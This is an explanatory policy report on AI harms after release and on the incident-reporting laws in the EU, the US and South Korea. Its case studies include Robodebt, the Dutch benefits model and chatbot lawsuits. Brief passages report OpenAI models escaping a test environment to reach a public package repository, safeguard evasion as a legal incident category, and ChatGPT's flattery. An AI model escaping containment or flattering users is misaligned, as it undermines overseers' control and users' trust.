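The department ran pilots in 2015 but never properly evaluated them, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It put the online system into full use in September 2016 without testing the screens on recipients. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots had made contact, which was an obvious warning because anyone who didn't respond would get an averaged debt by default. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those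 in the online process. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes an official who had worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers, policy staff or outsiders. Government lawyers had also warned that year that averaging might be unlawful.

Recipients and journalists exposed the errors within about three months of the full launch, when the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, but stopping the system took almost three more years. Members of a tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but their rulings were not published and the department kept using the method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate based on the information available to the system. Department employees had contributed a good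 deal to that report, and ministers then cited it against their critics. The government gave up averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that it could not prove a debt.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

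Compensation for the harm itself has been slower. A first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and claimants later reopened the case using evidence from the royal commission. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. That averages A$3,800 each before any deductions. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the full launch.

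### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair involved machine learning, though the model probably caused less of the damage than its reputation suggests. From April 2013 to November 2019, the national benefits service used a risk classification model on applications for rent and childcare benefit. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) explains how it worked. Staff supplied thousands of past applications that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect, and the model learned which features were associated with errors. Each month it scored applications and changes from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.05. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for, without seeing the score or the reason for it.

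One feature was the applicant's Dutch nationality, and lacking it raised the score. The deputy ombudsman questioned this in 2013, the year the model started. After hearing the service's explanation, the deputy accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in effect. In 2020, the Dutch privacy regulator ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

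The service evaluated the model mainly for its technical operation, the handling of cases and the money it brought in. In late 2019, officials took their first proper look at whom it selected. They found that people without a partner, people without Dutch nationality and families with an income below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. The service did not approve a data protection assessment until March 2021, eight months after it had scrapped the model.

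Selection delayed a payment or an increase, which alone could put a family in difficulty, and the harsh rules that followed could ruin the family. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials could reclaim all the childcare benefit a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

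Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers and journalists raised the alarm, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The affair became a national scandal in 2018. A parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over childcare benefits and the finance ministry €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

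An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), helps separate the model's role in the affair from that of the rules. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were recognised victims in early 2024. By the end of 2025, there were 43,753 recognised victims. Although the counts are from different dates, the model had apparently selected only about one in eight victims. This probably understates its effects, because most of the applications it selected were for rent benefit, while the compensation scheme is mainly about childcare.

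The study also compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that staff treated the first group more harshly. This offers little reassurance, because the other checks also targeted people considered high-risk, one of the two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable, and staff often treated applicants poorly whether or not the model had selected them. When childcare applicants failed to answer a letter fully, staff sent a reminder to 71 of the 221 whom the model had selected and to 14 of 197 in the comparison group, so a family could lose its benefit over one unanswered letter however accurate the model was.

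Repairing the damage had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Recognised victims get at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The repair operation's quick first test missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of the total.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

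Rotterdam's model is the clearest case of a fault in machine learning itself, because journalists obtained it and could run it. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model to rank roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. It was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, some of them caseworkers' subjective impressions. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* changed one piece of information at a time and measured how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch made an investigation more likely.

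Rotterdam's own audit office had already warned of possible bias in 2021, and the city then suspended the model. By then, unlike Amsterdam with Smart Check, Rotterdam had used its model on real claimants for years. The journalists could measure bias in the scores but could not count the people the city had investigated needlessly, so their work did not produce a list of victims to compensate.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

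Courts have not established that a chatbot caused a death in the best-known cases against OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had talked for months with one of the service's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders, agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. A settlement spares families a trial, but it also means no court decides whether the product was at fault.

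The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more suits followed that November. By February 2026 a court had grouped several cases, but none of the suits had gone to trial.

OpenAI tests its models' replies about suicide before release, so it knew about the risk. But in August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a test that scores one reply at a time would miss. The lawsuits are useful because they reveal whole conversations, although the families' lawyers choose the worst passages to quote in the complaints.

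Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. A US bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and secured lenders usually get paid before people with unproven claims. The winning bid for the platform in December was a little over $32 million, so anyone who has yet to settle may recover little from the company, even with a strong case. They could still recover damages from others, such as Google, if they can show that those others were liable.

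Users' conversations are part of the sale, and forty-two attorneys general objected to selling them. When the company announced the auction result in December, it said that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still needs a court's approval. If it goes through, a company that adult users did not choose will hold what they confided to a character. The exception for under-18s protects children's privacy, but their chats may also be the main evidence in a future lawsuit, so somebody has to preserve them.

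### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The people in the images had not used Grok themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images altered a photograph of a real person without consent.

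Officials acted much faster than they had in the benefits cases. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and within a month Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission had all opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Officials probably moved quickly largely because anyone could see the harm, whereas a claimant with a wrong debt notice has to persuade each official separately.

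People made the requests in plain words and Grok complied millions of times, so a tester who tried a few dozen such requests would almost certainly have caught this fault without better forecasting or a long trial.

### Why vulnerable people meet errors first

Benefit claimants can't switch to another provider, and they have little to live on while they appeal. Even parents already in the Dutch compensation scheme face long delays. Courts had ordered the compensation service 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In Australia, some recipients could not deal with the online system because of a disability or distress. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that markers of vulnerability on a person's file no longer expire automatically.

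Lack of choice is a weaker explanation for chatbots, because a child can in principle close one. Children and people in crisis are probably exposed more because they are less likely to recognise bad advice, and because chatbots are available when other help is not.

Another common explanation is that test data include too few vulnerable people. Studies of model errors partly support this. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, invented words in 1.7 per cent of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, and 1.2 per cent of those of other speakers. People with aphasia pause for longer, and the model tended to fill silences with text. Testing on more such recordings would have revealed the problem. OpenAI has since released newer speech models.

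Poole-Dayan and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 the same year, adding a short biography of the user to each question. The models tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or poor English. The researchers repeated the same questions for different users, so the drop in accuracy came from the biographies rather than a lack of knowledge. Adding questions about poor people's lives to the test set would not have revealed this. However, the biographies were invented, real users rarely introduce themselves that way, and all three models have since been replaced.

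The benefit cases don't fit the explanation well. Robodebt did not learn from data. The Dutch model's training examples kept growing as reviewers added cases it had selected, so the groups it picked most often were, if anything, well represented. The service also added randomly chosen applications. As the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, it gave nationality less and less weight, until the service removed that factor. Better data did help, but it took more than five years. The ministry acknowledges that low-income families also stood out because they receive the largest benefits. A rule that forgave small mistakes would have helped these families more than better data.

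### What incident databases count

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software to scan the news for possible incidents and group articles about the same event. Both depend heavily on the press, so they are likely to miss harm that no journalist hears about, especially in countries with few reporters, and harm reported only in languages they don't cover.

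An entry can also appear long after the harm began. One press report on the Dutch affair in the AI Incident Database dates from April 2022, nine years after the risk model went into use. It still helps investigators because it connects the tax authorities' blacklist to the risk model, showing that being on the blacklist raised a person's risk score for childcare benefit.

Counting the entries is much less useful, because a case with 43,753 recognised victims can count as one incident, just as one embarrassing chatbot reply can. The total also depends on what the editors consider AI. The database includes Robodebt, for example, although it was a fixed rule.

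Even a perfect count of incidents would not give a rate without the number of uses. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from 100 million to 300 million. If all AI use had grown that fast, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half (1.56 divided by 3 is 0.52). This calculation shows that the rate can fall while the count rises. It doesn't show that AI became safer, because most incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT and journalists were also paying more attention to AI. Mandatory incident reports would reduce the number of missing cases, but regulators would still need figures on use to calculate a rate.

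Incident databases are better for learning what can go wrong, since one well-documented case is enough for that. A city that wants to buy a fraud model can read about earlier ones in an afternoon and then ask the seller about nationality, appeals and reminder letters.

### Proving that a system caused the harm

Some harms are easy to attribute. An official could check a Robodebt bill by recalculating it from the person's payslips. A sexualised image made by Grok is itself the harm, and the user's request appears above it. It is much harder to show that a debt notice caused someone's depression, or that a chatbot contributed to a death.

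Under the settlement terms proposed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people who had paid money they didn't owe could take a fixed sum, expected to be between A$750 and A$1,750. Anyone who wanted more had to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the debt "materially contributed" to their loss. Claims for psychiatric illness needed support from a medical practitioner and were capped at A$50,000. Bereaved relatives had to show both that the debt contributed to the death and that the death contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness of their own.

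Proving that something "materially contributed" to a harm is easier than proving that the harm would not have happened without it. The easier standard is sensible because people who were already ill or in debt when the notice arrived were the most likely to suffer badly, and they could hardly ever meet the stricter one.

The Dutch government asks for less proof at first and pays a recognised victim the minimum of €30,000 without requiring evidence of a loss that large. The newspaper *NRC* reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the minister responsible calls the report incorrect and incomplete. The minister argues that postal records can show that the service sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. The minister also refuses to reassess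 everyone, which would be the only way to settle the question.

Parents who want their actual losses calculated must show that the affair plausibly caused them. The government estimates that the committee that used to assess these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, and it now steers parents towards standard amounts instead. Some overpayment seems acceptable to me here, because the state lost or failed to keep much of the evidence that parents would need.

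Lawsuits over chatbots are harder still, because some users would have died by suicide whatever the chatbot said. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If 800 million users had that rate, about 72,000 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Nobody could tell by counting deaths whether a product had raised the risk by 1 per cent, adding about 720 deaths, or had prevented the same number.

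A transcript is better evidence about one person. If a chatbot discouraged a teenager from telling his parents how he felt, a jury can judge whether that was a defect and whether it probably mattered. But the jury can't tell from the transcript what he would have done without the chatbot, or how many other users the same model persuaded to ask for help.

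## Legal duties after release

A court can usually make a company hand over its records only after somebody sues. A reporting law can alert a regulator to harm much sooner, even if the victim doesn't know an AI system was involved. How much the regulator learns depends on which events the law covers. Some of the most important duties have no practical effect yet.

These are the main duties as they stood on 5 December 2026.

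| Duty | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Largest fine | In effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer tells the provider and the national authority | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | "Without undue delay", or immediately for a serious incident | €15m or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider tells the national authority | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most urgent cases | Mostly set by national law | On paper since August 2026, in practice from December 2027 |
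| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a very capable general-purpose model tells the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | €15m or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1m per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer tells the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |

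In the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. In the two state laws, a frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing than that therefore falls outside both state laws.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are medical devices or safety parts of other regulated products, and others because of how they are used, for example in hiring, deciding on welfare benefits or triaging emergency patients.

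The European Commission's *Article 26* has the broadest trigger. A deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority, even if nobody has been harmed yet. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short given that the Dutch benefits service took more than six years to properly examine whom its risk model selected.

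The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to monitor the system after deployment by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. It does not require the provider to publish the results or send them to a regulator. The Commission was supposed to set a compulsory template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but it now has until September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. Two providers of similar systems may therefore measure different things, and an authority that asks both for their error rates may be unable to compare them.

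Article 73 covers serious incidents. As Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out, these are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

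*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to act.

Because the deadline starts only when a provider becomes aware of a problem, the provider has a reason not to look for one. Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring monitoring. Authorities can also investigate for themselves. The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

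### Why most of these duties are dormant

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities, so keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much.

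The delay covers Article 26 but not Articles 72 and 73, as the list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Many web pages therefore still give August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. That date is formally correct but misleading, because Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also delayed. Until December 2027, a provider can reasonably say it has no high-risk system to report on.

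Many older systems will be exempt even then, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. If a company sells one copy of a triage program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program to other hospitals for years without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption will probably matter most for fixed risk scores, since companies change chatbots often.

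### Pilots on real people

Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people before it goes on the market. The provider must submit a plan to the authority, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. The provider must be able to reverse the system's decisions and must report serious incidents. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that a company can't avoid these rules by calling its product a beta version.

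Under Article 60, Amsterdam would probably have needed consent from every applicant in its Smart Check pilot. This would have protected applicants from unwanted investigations, but those who agreed might have been the ones with the least to hide, and the city would then have learned less about everyone else. The public might not have heard about the pilot, because only authorities can see a test's register entry unless the provider agrees to publish it.

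### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, Article 55 has applied to the most capable of these, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

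The July amendments did not change these duties, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can now ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether it can do this when a model causes an incident during testing, before the model is on the market. The issue came up in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and reached RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required.

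The AI Office also supervises most products that a company builds on its own model, including ChatGPT. It can inspect offices, order a company to preserve data, and demand access to a system and explanations of it. If the company refuses, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But the Office can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act. OpenAI would not have had to report its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, because the estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT caused a serious incident.

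One new EU rule requires companies to respond to harm after release. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if this use is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. Grok's behaviour in late 2025 looks like the reason for such a rule, but the ban applies only to images that expose intimate parts or depict sexual activity, so it would not cover many of the pictures Grok made of women in bikinis.

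### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of critical safety incident: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, injuries caused by a developer's loss of control of a model, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards, whether or not anyone is injured.

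The law defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

An incident report can be brief. According to the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must give the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say how many people were using the model, so the state can't calculate an incident rate per user. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which are due every three months,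 according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they can't read the developers' reports, which are exempt from public-records requests.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same four items in a report. The main difference is that reports are due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules. IRMI notes that the act gives individuals no right to sue, so only the state can enforce it.

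Both states' laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, California's maximum fine per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum would be at least 15 times as much.

### Federal measures in the United States

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States still has no standard, compulsory way to report AI failures, whereas companies have to report aviation accidents and the side effects of medicines.

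In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order doesn't require companies to get a licence, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October article in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

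The government could therefore take a model away from its users for 19 days without any law on AI incidents. But neither measure requires a developer to report errors to the government after release. Early access could reveal a dangerous ability, but not, for example, how many people acted on bad advice from a chatbot.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing must set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the science ministry the results of their safety measures. These results show the ministry how a developer manages risk, but may not cover every incident. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a small sum for a large developer. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first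 year.

### A hospital chatbot that endangers 40 patients

Suppose a small software company builds a chatbot on a large developer's model and sells it to a hospital. From September to November 2026, the chatbot tells 40 patients with kidney disease to take ibuprofen, which can damage their kidneys further. One patient dies, two suffer lasting kidney damage and the other 37 come to no serious harm.

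| Who | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | No duty under the AI Act yet, though national health law may require a report | Probably has to report the three serious cases to the state health department within five days |
| Software company | Reports to the medical-device authority if the chatbot is a medical device, otherwise no duty | Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration within 30 days if the chatbot is a medical device, otherwise no duty |
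| Model developer | Reports the three serious cases to the AI Office if it learns of them and its model has systemic risk | No duty under SB 53 |

SB 53 doesn't apply because bad medical advice isn't one of the listed catastrophes. Even 400 deaths would not qualify if they came from 400 separate conversations in which the model gave wrong answers.

The most useful duties in this example come from older health laws. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers incidents that "might have led" to a death or serious harm, so all 40 conversations could count, while the AI Act's definition covers only events that do lead to harm. US device rules also cover malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. If none of the 40 patients had been harmed, these device rules would be the only ones in the table that still clearly required a report.

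Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. It probably is one if it is sold to advise patients on their medicines, but probably not if it is sold to book appointments, even if patients ask it about ibuprofen and it answers. In that case, the software company would have no duty to tell anyone in either place.

The hospital might also never connect the cases. Forty conversations in three months is fewer than one every two days, and the staff who treat the dying patient may not know he or she had asked a chatbot. California requires a hospital to tell the patient or family about an adverse event it reports, but none of these laws clearly requires anyone to warn the other 37 patients.

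The EU's rules would be stronger for a similar chatbot first sold in 2029, if it counted as high-risk. As soon as the hospital had reason to suspect a danger, perhaps after the second or third patient, it would have to suspend the chatbot and alert the authority. If the chatbot were a medical device, though, the provider would still report the death under the device rules, because Article 73 reporting for devices covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

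### Slow and widespread harm

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) lists spotting harmful patterns early as one purpose of incident reporting, but the reporting triggers are poorly suited to it. Even if Article 55 had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to report ChatGPT's flattery only if there was evidence that it had probably led to serious harm. A chatbot that made a million pupils slightly worse at maths would not trigger any of the duties in the table.

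The EU's reporting trigger is much broader than the American ones because it includes violations of fundamental rights. The Dutch risk model, which discriminated by nationality, could have counted as a serious incident without proof of financial loss. But the benefits service had built the model itself, so it would have had to report its own discrimination. The duty would probably not have covered Robodebt, since the AI Act generally excludes programs that only apply rules written by people.

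Some laws do deal with patterns. Medical device makers in the EU must report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. From July 2027, California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will receive this figure without anyone having to prove that a chatbot caused a death, though it won't show whether the chatbots helped.

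### The case for narrow triggers

Lawmakers had reason to keep the triggers narrow, because a company needs to know on the day of an incident whether it has to report it. A threshold of fifty deaths is clearer than one of "harmful advice", which is open to interpretation. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

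Duplicate reports also cost money. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as adding to a patchwork of state standards. A developer with a serious incident in 2027 may have to report it to California, New York and the AI Office, under different definitions and deadlines. New York has tried to limit this duplication by letting the state's new office accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules instead, according to Davis Polk.

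Over-reporting is the more serious objection. Suppose a health chatbot answers a million questions a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 answers, and the company running it has to report every case. An automated checker that caught all 1,000 dangerous answers but wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the safe ones would produce about 6,000 reports a day, five sixths of them false alarms. If each report took ten minutes to read, a regulator would need about 125 full-time staff for this one product, and they could easily miss an important report.

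A broad reporting duty could even reduce what companies know about their own systems, because some would record fewer errors if every recorded error led to a report. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps regulators, plaintiffs and competitors find them, while a company that says little avoids this disadvantage.

These arguments work well against requiring a separate report for every mistake, but much less well against requiring regular totals. The chatbot's maker could send a regulator one table a month with the number of health conversations, the number its checker flagged and the checker's error rate. The table would take little time to read, and a sudden rise would be visible whether or not anyone had died. The company would still have a reason to use a checker that found few problems, so the regulator would need the power to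 test the checker.

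## Audits of regulators and of live reporting systems

Most new laws on reporting AI incidents are too recent for anyone to know whether they work. Older schemes for hiring software, medical devices and driverless cars have produced several years of evidence, and auditors and researchers have examined some of these schemes closely.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain software to score or rank job applicants have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their website, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum,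 so it allows an employer to keep using software with a published ratio of 0.5.

Few employers publish audits or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

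The missing audits don't prove that employers are breaking the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One company may therefore need an audit while another using the same program doesn't. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

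Employers also have a reason to stay silent. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to any applicant who wants to sue for discrimination, and losing such a case could cost an employer much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation.

### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring software in those two years.

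The city's telephone hotline was part of the reason. The auditors made 12 test calls, and only three got through to the right department. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, so some may turn out to be harmless. But the 32 companies came from researchers'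 lists of employers that had published an audit, so all of them had at least tried to comply, and the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

The department was badly prepared for the job. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that it "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Lack of money was only part of the problem, because the department's reviewers used neither its workbook for investigations nor the experts available in the city's technology office. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's team concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

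The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of the software. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported, citing its limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. The second reason is circular, since a department that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them.

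Enforcement may now improve. Law firm WilmerHale's warning to companies, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. The department's priorities include algorithmic decisions. But the city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a state audit found the city still relies on agencies to report which tools they use.

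### What a published bias audit can hide

Even if every employer complied, the audits would miss a lot because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Most of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected report ratios of 0.8 or higher, but the researchers found that many of the audited tools could be below 0.8 once they allowed for missing data. For example, suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex and 160 of each advance, giving a ratio of 1. Another 200 applicants, half of them men and half women, leave the question blank. If 50 of these men advance and none of the women do, the true rates are 42 per cent for men and 32 per cent for women, and the ratio falls to 0.76. That is an extreme assumption about the applicants who left the question blank.

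Combining data from different jobs can also hide bias. If a program advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs, both groups advance at 30 per cent overall, and the ratio of their rates is 1. Within each kind of job, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits did not make clear how the data had been combined.

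Old audits also disappear because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replace each year's audit with the next one at the same web address. Nobody can then follow a tool's record unless someone saved a copy.

### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more experience than New York's department. It has cleared 1,357 AI devices, more than three quarters of them for radiology, but only three had been tested for their effect on patients' outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. For most devices, the maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. The FDA therefore depends heavily on learning about problems after clearance.

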